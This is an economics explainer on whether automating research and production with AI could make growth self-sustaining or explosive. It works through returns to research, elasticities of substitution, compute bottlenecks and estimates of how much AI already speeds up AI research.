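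The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage increase in productivity, so a 1% gain counts the same in 1950 as it does today. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Under their definition, Fort and colleagues' title states much the same conclusion.

Fort and colleagues' evidence on the remaining growth matters more for r. If growth slowed for reasons unrelated to research, Bloom and colleagues were wrong to blame the slowdown on ideas getting harder to find, and leaving the slowdown out would raise r from 0.29 to 0.35. But if a large part of past growth never came from research, r should be lower. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

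Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can change the number of patents even when research stays the same. If patents have become easier to get, patents per dollar could have risen even as useful discoveries fell. But the steady link between patents and firms' growth makes this less likely.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, machine researchers could produce many more inventions without raising productivity much. The r for the whole economy would still be low, because it covers every step between research and higher output.

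### Why λ and φ are hard to separate

The research equation implies a rule for how productivity growth changes:

yearly % change in the growth rate = λ × growth of research − φ × growth of productivity

If growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of research equals φ times the growth rate of productivity. American research grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by 1.5%, so φ must be 2.9 times λ. A λ of 1 with a φ of 2.9 fits these figures exactly as well as a λ of 0.1 with a φ of 0.29, because the ratio is the same. Steady growth therefore can't be used to estimate λ and φ separately.

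American productivity growth did slow, however. The growth rate fell by about 0.8% a year in proportional terms, which is the measure the formula uses, so a rate of 2% would become 1.984% after one year. If growth slowed because ideas became harder to find, the ratio also depends on λ.

| λ | r if growth was really steady | r if harder ideas caused the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
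| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

When λ is low, more research does little to sustain growth. Much of the growth in the data is then left over from a time when ideas were easier to find, and it would eventually fade. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that dividing the growth rates can mislead when λ is small.

A sudden change in the amount of research would help to separate λ from φ. If research doubled overnight, productivity growth would immediately double if λ were 1, but rise by only 7% if λ were 0.1. We could then estimate φ from how long the boost lasted. Jones considers an economy whose productivity growth is falling from 2% towards 1%. Growth falls halfway to 1% in 14 years if φ is 3, but takes 203 years to do so if φ is 0.2.

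Research in rich countries has mostly grown gradually, and measured productivity is noisy. In American private business, for example, it fell by 0.1% in 2016 and rose by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research explains progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. This is probably because the data are poor rather than because research is useless, but it means we can conclude little from them about how much research it takes to raise productivity.

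Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 as a benchmark. They argue that duplication matters less when research expands over decades than when it doubles in a year, and they note that economists have no agreed value for λ. A meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues finds fairly strong duplication, which puts λ well below 1. Another meta-analysis finds that new ideas become harder to discover only slowly. Together, the two results imply an r of 1, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use elsewhere in their paper. Studies of this kind often measure ideas by patents, so it isn't clear that this value belongs in the d + r condition.

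Both parameters might also differ when machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could be higher because a research budget could pay for one larger system instead of many separate brains that communicate slowly. They also cite an argument that φ could be lower because large AI models may be able to consider combinations of ideas that are too big for a human mind. These are reasonable guesses, but we can't test them with data on human researchers.

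### The d that each estimate requires

| Basis for r | r | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|
| American data, if λ is 0.1 and harder ideas caused the slowdown | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Jones's assumed third, in neutral units | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| American data, without gains from better use of existing resources | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2017 version | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Published version, as Erdil and Besiroglu report it | 0.32 | 0.68 |
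| American productivity growth divided by research growth | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, if in neutral units | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Two meta-analyses | 1 | 0 |
| Software alone, counting only researchers | above 1 | none needed |
| Chips alone, ignoring spillovers | about 5 | none needed |

The rows for chips and software describe what would happen if those technologies were the whole economy. For the actual economy, plausible break-even values range from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9. Average returns to scale from firm-level studies, converted to final output, were between 0.89 and 1.09. A fully automated economy would therefore have high enough returns to sustain its own growth at any of these values of r. At the lowest r, however, even a small dependence on land or other scarce inputs could bring returns below the break-even value.

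### If something else limits growth

All these break-even values assume that more research leads to faster progress. Several accounts of growth deny this or make it conditional.

In some fully endogenous models, waiting for experiments gives research a maximum speed. The history of chips fits this account rather well, since 18 times as much research produced the same 35% a year. But chipmakers would then have multiplied their spending for very little, which is hard to believe unless they were racing one another. If technology grows at a fixed maximum rate, r drops out of the condition, and in the long run

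growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − d)

Growth sustains itself at any d below 1 but accelerates only if d is at least 1, so the threshold for acceleration rises from 0.68 to 1. Growth just below that threshold could still be extremely fast. If technology could improve by at most 3% a year, output would grow by 4.6% a year with a d of 0.35, and by 30% with a d of 0.9. The maximum rate of improvement might also rise as technology improves, for example if better computers let researchers run more experiments at once. Trammell and Korinek think economists can only speculate about how quickly it would rise.

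Falling profits could limit research before any technical obstacle does, because faster invention gives each inventor less time to earn money before a better product replaces theirs. Economists call this replacement *creative destruction*, and models that emphasise it are known as Schumpeterian. Trammell and Korinek point out that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't predict explosive growth. In one model, AI even slows growth. Each invention takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one, which shortens the time firms can profit from the other and discourages them from investing in it.

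In a Schumpeterian economy, d + r > 1 means only that accelerating growth is technically possible. The proof assumed that a constant share of output goes to research, but here that share would fall as growth sped up. If profits allow technology to grow only at some steady rate, the threshold for acceleration is again d = 1. But this obstacle seems easier to remove than a limit on the speed of experiments. Governments could pay for research directly, and a firm that expected to make every later version of its product would have less to fear from new inventions.

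Researchers may also need information that only real production can provide. Engineers learn how a factory fails by running it, and AI developers have relied on the text and images that people put on the internet. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a large number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually run short of such information unless the economy grew too. If useful information grows in proportion to output, the d + r condition doesn't change, because it already assumes that research input grows that way. But a software loop could no longer run far ahead of the rest of the economy. The threshold would be much higher if the information had to come from people, such as patients in medical trials. Their number doesn't rise with output, so that part of research would remain a fixed input, and if nothing could replace it, d alone would have to reach 1.

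Many economists see institutions, such as secure property rights and competent government, as a deeper cause of growth than research. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this should reduce confidence that a larger workforce would by itself lead to explosive growth. Jones gives the example of Italy and Spain, where productivity declined for two decades although people had almost certainly not forgotten how to make things. Jones thinks the logical explanation is that these countries used their existing resources less well.

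If better institutions caused part of American productivity growth, the standard calculation wrongly attributes that part to research. If they caused half of it, r would be 0.16 and the break-even d 0.84. An economy can't simply buy better institutions with its output as it buys machines. The American estimate also comes from a country whose institutions were already good enough to turn a lot of research into growth, so r could be lower elsewhere even with the same machines doing the research.

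## Machines that replace all labour in production, in research, or in both

In an economy where people do all the work, a 1% rise in output allows 1% more machines, which raise output by roughly another 0.35%. Replacing people with machines in production would add labour's elasticity, 0.65, to this feedback, and replacing researchers would add r, which is 0.32 in the usual US estimate.

| What machines replace | Further output from each 1% rise | Growth with a constant population |
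|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35% | Fades |
| Researchers only | 0.67% | Fades more slowly |
| Production workers only | 1% | Continues even without new ideas |
| Everyone | 1.32% | Accelerates |

Automating production has the larger effect because labour's elasticity is about twice r. If land is ignored, automating production brings the feedback to 1 regardless of what research achieves. Automating research alone does so only if r supplies the full 0.65.

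### Production only

Trammell and Korinek start from an economy in which machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = A · K + B · L

Here A is what one machine produces in a year and B is what one person produces. The output elasticity of capital is the fraction of output that machines produce, so it approaches 1 only as machines come to produce nearly all output. Adding 1% more machines raises output by 0.5% when machines produce half of it, and by 0.99% when they produce 99%.

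Trammell and Korinek also work out when firms would start to build machine workers. With capital's elasticity at 0.35, building them becomes profitable once the equipment per human worker is worth more than about 54% of a machine worker's cost. If the average worker uses $200,000 of equipment, firms would build machine workers that cost less than about $370,000, provided each does one person's job and lasts as long as other equipment. Equipment per worker rises as an economy grows, so even an expensive machine worker eventually becomes worth building, whether or not AI keeps improving.

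Once machines produce nearly everything, the economy can grow without new ideas. If technology also improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the economy, the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat this as one kind of singularity in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the 2019 chapter behind the d + r condition. Trammell and Korinek define a *Type I* growth explosion as one in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date, and a *Type II* explosion as one in which output becomes infinite on a particular date.

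If only production were automated, people would presumably still do the research. A constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress, but this is still enough to make growth accelerate. Suppose the machine economy that grows at 5% a year also has human researchers, who at first improve its technology by 1% a year. With r at 0.32 and λ at 1, output grows by 6% a year at the start, 8.9% after 50 years and 11% after 100. By then the researchers improve technology by only 0.24% a year, but every past improvement still helps machines make more machines.

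Machines might also replace people in making machines but not in making what people consume. The number of machines could then grow by 5% a year. With a capital elasticity of 0.35, consumption would grow by 1.75% a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it depends on a Cobb-Douglas function for consumer goods. If people and machines were gross complements in making those goods, consumption could grow in the long run only as fast as technology made workers more productive.

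### Research only

When people still produce the goods, d stays at 0.35 and growth sustains itself only if r is at least 0.65. The American estimate of r is 0.32, about half of that. The estimate that allows for the falling average ability of researchers is 0.6, slightly below the threshold.

Trammell and Korinek appear to set a much higher bar, since they require λ to be at least as large as β, their symbol for φ. But they measure technology by how much it multiplies each worker (B). In their model, output is proportional to B · L and research grows with output, so

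growth rate of B ∝ B^(−β) · (B · L)^λ = B^(λ−β) · L^λ

With a constant population, this rate falls as B rises unless λ/β is at least 1. A 1% rise in B raises output by 0.65%, so requiring λ/β to be at least 1 is the same as requiring r to be at least 0.65 in units of total factor productivity.

If the population grows, automating research raises the long-run growth rate even when r is too low for growth to sustain itself. With human researchers, the research input grows by n percent a year, like the population, and B grows by n × λ/β. With machine researchers, the research input grows as fast as output, which is the growth of B plus n. Writing g for the growth rate of B,

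g = (λ/β) × (g + n), so g = n × λ/(β − λ)

Trammell and Korinek put λ/β at one third. At that value, automating research raises growth per person from a third of population growth to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1%. With the correctly converted figure of 0.49, automating research roughly doubles growth per person, from 0.49% to 0.97%.

Near the threshold, small differences in r change this result greatly. An r of 0.6 becomes 0.92 after conversion, and long-run growth per person becomes 12 times population growth. If the 0.6 is already in labour-augmenting units, the multiple is only 1.5. The higher figure also has little practical meaning, because growth approaches it slowly. With λ at 1 and population growth of 1% a year, an economy that starts from its old growth rate would take about 250 years to get halfway to 12%.

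The temporary effects could matter far more than the long-run rate. By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. Ten more doublings would take a little over eight years and increase the number of virtual researchers about a thousandfold. With r at 0.32, a thousandfold increase in research eventually raises productivity about ninefold, and output about thirtyfold once investment has caught up.

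Those researchers could also work on replacing people in production. Trammell and Korinek think this might make a temporary acceleration permanent, since machines that can do all production work are possible in principle. If they are right, an economy that has automated only research will probably go on to automate production too.

### When machines do everything

When d is 1, any positive r takes the sum above 1 and produces a Type II explosion. The mathematician Irving John Good argued in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Aghion and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on the returns to accumulated capability. In their simplest case, summarised in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its existing capability. Growth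 decays towards zero if each gain is harder to achieve than the last, while capability becomes infinite in finite time if returns are increasing.

Their condition for hyperbolic growth is ξ/(1 − α) > φ, where α is capital's exponent in production and ξ is its exponent in research. This condition doesn't require machines to replace everyone. But with φ at about 3.1 and α at 0.35, ξ would have to be above 2, and replacing every researcher would raise ξ only to λ, which economists usually assume is at most 1.

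In the same chapter, Aghion and colleagues also caution that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Even a very strong loop in which machines improve machines could produce little growth if it needs an input that it can't increase.

### A network of research sectors

All these conditions treat technology as a single quantity, but AI could automate software research long before it automates research on drugs or steel. Davidson and colleagues therefore model several research sectors. In their technological feedback loop, progress or automation in one sector can make research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. In their economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research.

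A matrix can show whether the two loops are strong enough for explosive growth. It covers everything that accumulates, such as each technology and the stock of machines, and each entry is how much a 1% rise in one raises the yearly additions to another. Growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

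An economy with one technology and one kind of machine shows what this means. If machines do everything, r is 0.32 and λ is 1, the matrix is

| | Effect of 1% better technology | Effect of 1% more machines |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly additions to technology | −1.1% | +1% |
| Yearly additions to machines | +1% | +1% |

If technology rises by 1% and the number of machines stays the same, the additions to technology fall by 1.1%, because the remaining ideas are harder to find and the extra output only partly makes up for this. If the number of machines also rises by 2.5%, the additions to technology rise by 1.4% (2.5 − 1.1), and the additions to machines rise by 3.5% (1 + 2.5). Each of these increases is 1.4 times the increase in the corresponding stock, and this multiple is the eigenvalue. Because the additions grow faster than the stocks, the percentage growth rates rise.

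If people still do the production, each entry in the right-hand column becomes 0.35% and the eigenvalue falls to 0.56, so growth fades. Setting the eigenvalue to 1 gives λ/φ = 1 − d, so the general condition includes d + r = 1 as a special case.

Feedback loops in several sectors can together produce explosive growth even if each would fade alone. Suppose that better software and better chips both multiply the number of machine researchers, and that these researchers work on both. If research rises by 1%, software and chips each eventually improve by a percentage equal to their own r, so the number of machine researchers rises by the sum of the two. Software with an r of 0.9 would fade alone, but adding chips with an r of just over 0.1 would bring the sum above the threshold of 1. The usual estimate of r for chips is about 5. However, a better chip design adds no researchers until a factory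 has made the chips, and this delay slows the loop without changing the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

### What the six-year result depends on

The returns to software research make a large difference to the date. With a fixed number of chips and no other feedback loop, machine researchers who improve their own software take it to infinity after

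1 / (g × λ × (1 − 1/r)) years

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, meaning that each year a developer needs only a third as much computing power to train a model of given ability. This makes g about 1.1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates of r for software, and applying the formula to them gives very different dates.

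| Evidence | r | Years to infinity if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Never | Never |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 14 | 28 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Tadepalli reports that Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI companies' staff has grown roughly 140% a year since late 2022. If software efficiency triples each year, dividing the two growth rates gives an r of about 1.25. The software loop alone would then reach infinity in about four and a half years if λ is 1, or about nine years if λ is 0.5. A singularity within six years is therefore plausible in this kind of model, but the evidence on r and λ is too weak to rule out a much later one, or none at all.

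Infinite progress in software would also have to spread to the rest of the economy, where the simulation automates only 5% of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If AI became a million times better at 5% of the tasks in drug research, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that the amount of research would double, and further improvements in AI would raise it without limit. If the tasks are instead gross complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinitely good AI would raise the amount of research by only 11%.

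Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. So if tasks are gross complements, the pace of automation after the first 5% of tasks matters much more than automating that first 5%.

Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation within AI research is advancing fast enough for a software explosion. The usual models assume that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that a large enough crowd of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion needs both more research from each unit of computing power and a fast enough fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. Each requirement has its own returns ratio, and both ratios have to exceed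 1.

The estimated ratio is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. Tadepalli then draws the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence, and both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. This figure depends on the chosen ranges, so, as Tadepalli notes, it isn't the probability of an explosion. It does show how close the efficiency estimate is to the threshold of 1.

The 3.45 is less certain than it looks. It relies on METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The length AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. One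 year at that pace would automate 92% of that work. This seems too fast for real research, which includes long, untidy projects that timed test tasks are unlikely to represent well.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Machine researchers need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and the final training of its models took 10%. Better software could multiply the number of machine researchers without adding chips for their experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit on experiments.

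Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. They use data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The two are gross substitutes if a 1% fall in the relative price of computing power leads firms to use more than 1% more of it per researcher. In their baseline estimate, firms use about 2.6% more, which is an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. If the two are gross substitutes, a growing number of machine researchers could make progress without more chips, perhaps by designing better experiments.

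But an experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to how a large one behaves, and the largest models need far more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure computing power by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the newest models. The estimated elasticity is then about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence, since the data cover only four firms and rely heavily on guesswork. For example, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power each firm used for experiments, so they assumed it was always the same multiple of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of possible experiments at the largest scale is therefore almost constant in their data, which makes the estimate of zero especially fragile. It is still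 more plausible that experiments have to grow with the models than that their size doesn't matter.

| Elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power | Condition for a software explosion with a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with equal weights | r above 2 |
| Below 1 | Each discovery makes the next one easier |

The middle row follows because 1% more machine researchers would then add only 0.5% to the research input. None of the software estimates above reaches 2. In the bottom row, a fixed number of chips limits the research input however many researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if progress made further progress easier, but progress became harder in nearly every industry that Bloom and colleagues studied.

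The threshold for the whole economy depends less on whether machine researchers and chips can replace each other, because an economy can use its output to buy chips. If machine researchers and chips both grow in proportion to output, the research input does too, even if neither can replace the other. The condition is still d + r > 1. Strong complementarity would therefore stop a software explosion, but not necessarily an explosion in a fully automated economy.

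But it would make a singularity within six years much harder to reach. If research could grow no faster than the computing power of the world's chips, and that power kept doubling every ten months, research would grow about 150-fold in six years rather than becoming infinite. That would probably still bring very rapid progress.

Training could run into a similar limit. Many past improvements in AI software mainly helped large models, so developers got the full benefit only when they trained with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond some point, better software doesn't help at all without more computing power. Machine researchers could then discover better methods but have to wait for enough chips to use them.

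Coordination among researchers could also become a bottleneck. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory doubles production, but a second research team that makes the same discoveries adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the work among them, and the tools for dividing it limit how many can work usefully at once. One such tool is a method that engineers at Anthropic developed for coordinating teams of AI agents.

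In Trammell's model, the usual threshold still applies if these tools improve at least as fast as the number of machine researchers grows. If the tools improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve, so an r above 1 for software no longer guarantees an explosion.

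### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues compare current evidence with what a software loop would need to sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. By their figures, the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported getting about four times as much done with AI. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points over the previous 14 months or so, so even a fourfold gain is only 9% per point. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point was about 4%.

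The 15% threshold assumes that r for software is 1. If r is 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. But the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and imprecise questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research, because engineers still have to wait for experiments to run.

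Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research made by its models and by human researchers. Models released in 2025 beat the humans half of the time, and a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures the increase in use, but not how much faster the research went.

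Even if AI doubled the pace of progress, the feedback loop of AI improving AI could still be too weak to sustain itself. If each 1% improvement in AI led to a further 0.5%, the improvements would add up to 2% and then stop. We could show that the loop sustains itself only if progress kept accelerating while the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed the same, but AI companies have been rapidly increasing both.

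## Machines that replace only part of labour

So far, machines have replaced people in some tasks but not others. An economy that automates this way can keep adding machines while its number of workers stays fixed. How long it keeps growing then depends on how well the extra machines make up for the shortage of workers.

### How easily machines substitute for workers

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, ε. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of using a machine. If ε is 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker. Labour's share of income rises, because the higher pay outweighs the shift to machines. If ε is 2, firms use about 20% more machines per worker and labour's share falls. As with researchers and computing power, capital and labour are gross complements when ε is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. In a Cobb-Douglas function,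 ε is exactly 1.

A more general function allows any value:

Y = Y₀ · (π · (K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − π) · (L/L₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is (ε − 1)/ε, π is capital's initial share of income, and the zeros mark starting values. The table applies the function to the economy with 100 machines, 100 workers and an output of 100, where capital initially receives a third of income.

| ε | Output with twice the machines | Output with 100 times the machines | Capital's share with 100 times the machines |
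|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 119 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 149 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 126 | 464 | 33% |
| 2 | 130 | 1,600 | 83% |
| Perfect substitutes | 133 | 3,400 | 98% |

The elasticity makes little difference when the number of machines doubles, but an enormous difference when that number rises 100-fold. Economists mostly observe small changes, which is one reason the elasticity is hard to estimate.

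Nearly all estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, which examines how publication bias and the choice of method affect the results and arrives at a mean of 0.3. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti cited the same meta-analysis for a typical value of about 0.5. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. No value from 0.3 to 0.7 would let an economy grow for long by adding more of its present machines.

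### Good substitutes can still be too unproductive

Growth models often treat an ε above 1 as the point where capital can drive growth alone. To see when this is true, hold the number of workers constant and divide output by capital:

Y/K = (Y₀/K₀) · (π + (1 − π) · (K/K₀)^(−ρ))^(1/ρ)

When ε is above 1, ρ is positive, so the second term inside the brackets shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate. Output per unit of capital falls, but never below

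(Y₀/K₀) · π^(1/ρ)

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, ε, is 1 or less, output per unit of capital falls towards zero as capital accumulates. When ε is above 1, output per unit of capital stays above a positive floor, and growth can continue without new technology only if the saving rate times that floor exceeds the depreciation rate.

The figures below are illustrative round numbers, not published estimates. Capital is worth three years of output (Y₀/K₀ = 1/3) and receives a third of income. People save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, so each unit of capital has to produce at least 0.2 units a year.

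| ε | Floor on output per unit of capital | Investment at the floor, as a share of capital | Output when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 times the start |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 times |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.9% | 1.37 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.111 | 2.8% | 1.50 times |

Growth eventually stops in every row, even when machines are perfect substitutes for people. In the bottom row, a machine that costs one unit adds only a ninth of a unit a year, and a quarter of that is not enough to replace the machine as it wears out. Trammell and Korinek allow for this case when they say perfect substitution brings rapid growth unless people save very little or machines reproduce themselves slowly.

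Machines would have to become 1.8 times as productive to sustain growth in the bottom row, and 5.4 times as productive if ε were 2. If they improved by 2% a year, this would take about 30 years in the first case and 85 in the second. So whether an economy is past the threshold depends as much on the cost of a machine relative to what it produces as on the elasticity.

### Tasks as weak links

A single elasticity of substitution between capital and labour combines two questions, whether a machine can do a task and whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Task models treat these separately. In Jones and Tonetti's version, output requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms do each task with either machines or people, whichever costs less. A machine that can do a task is a perfect substitute for a person in that task, but more of one task does not easily make up for less of another.

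When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output, even if the others can be done in unlimited amounts. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks *weak links*. For example, a hospital that can read a million scans an hour can't treat more patients without more nurses. Jones points out that a phone contains about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet economic growth hasn't sped up.

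Task models also explain how capital and labour can be complements today and substitutes later. If the set of automated tasks is fixed, firms can use an extra machine only for those tasks, but if they can automate more tasks, they can also use it to take over a task from a worker. Capital and labour are then closer substitutes for each other than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti conclude that estimates of ε between capital and labour are an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, so they choose a value as low as 0.3 for the latter.

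If machines can do every task at some cost, equipment per worker eventually rises high enough that firms start building machine workers. Trammell and Korinek show that capital and labour are from then on perfect substitutes at the margin, because hiring one more person saves the firm from building one machine worker. An estimate of 0.3 from past data therefore doesn't rule out growth driven by machines. But a single essential task that no machine can do would rule out such growth in the long run.

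### How much automation would be enough?

The calculation is simplest if tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Suppose machines have the same exponent, x, in production and in research, and people supply the rest of both. Each 1% rise in output then leads to a further x% through production and r · x% through research, so growth sustains itself if

x + r · x ≥ 1, or x ≥ 1/(1 + r)

With Erdil and Besiroglu's r of 0.32, the threshold is 1/1.32, or about 76%. Capital already has an exponent of about 0.35 in production, so machines would have to take over about 63% of labour's current contribution.

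| r | Share machines must reach in both production and research |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.32 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |

On this calculation, growth begins to accelerate when capital receives 76% of income, so workers could still be earning about a quarter of income at that point. Capital's share of income can be very different from the share of tasks that machines do. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023, while capital received 42% of income. If tasks had equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function, the two shares would be equal, and production would already be past the 76% threshold.

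Capital's share of income differs from the share of tasks automated because automated tasks become cheap. When tasks are complements, people spend a smaller share of income on a task as machines get better at it, and a larger share on the work that humans still do. Further automation raises capital's share only if it outweighs this effect. The Cobb-Douglas function leaves the effect out, so automating 76% of tasks is probably too low a threshold for self-sustaining growth in a real economy. If a fixed set of tasks stays human and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, automating any share short of 100% would not sustain growth forever.

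### One-time gains

Partial automation can still make an economy much richer. Suppose people do every task at first, and machines then become unlimitedly productive at all but a share f of them. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those now has 1/f times as many people. Output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ now describes substitution between tasks. If a tenth of tasks stay human and ρ is −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), output rises 100-fold. Tenfold comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task. The other tenfold comes from removing the other tasks as constraints. With ρ at −1, tasks combine like the stages of a job that have to follow one another, so if nine of ten equal stages take no time, the whole job takes a tenth as long.

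| Elasticity between tasks | Gain if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| Close to 0 | None | 10-fold |

Even a one-time gain can bring very fast growth if it arrives quickly. A 100-fold gain spread over 20 years would mean growth of 26% a year, compared with 4.7% a year if it took a century. Erdil and Besiroglu count a sudden wave of automation as a separate route to explosive growth, although the surge might be temporary.

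The 100-fold figure describes an economy that starts with no machines. The same reasoning gives smaller gains when applied to Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, with an elasticity of 0.3. The size of the gain then depends on what "90% automation" means. Raising the automated share of all tasks from 81% to 90%, with unlimited productivity in every automated task, would multiply output by about three. Automating 90% of the tasks that people still do, which would leave them 1.9% of all tasks, would multiply it by about 34.

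Jones and Tonetti also calculate what society would gain if machines became infinitely good at particular kinds of work. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, they calculate a gain of only 18%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones's journal article of summer 2026 gives a gain of 19% when cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula produces this result if the elasticity is 0.2.

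These small gains assume that nothing else changes, so workers who earned half of all pay have nothing to do. If they moved into the remaining human work and were equally good at it, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 18%. If the equipment used in that work then doubled, GDP would be about 2.4 times its original level. Retraining millions of office workers as nurses and electricians would be slow, and many would be worse at the new job, so the smaller figures make sense for the first few years, but they are a poor guide to the effect of automating all cognitive work over decades.

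### Jones and Tonetti's history of automation

To learn how quickly weak links disappeared in the past, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No official statistics record this, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches and summarises published sources, to list tasks that have been essential since at least 1950 and that a person could in principle do. The system then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates.

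In American private business, the estimated share of tasks that were automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. In the computer and electronics industry, the rate was 4.2%.

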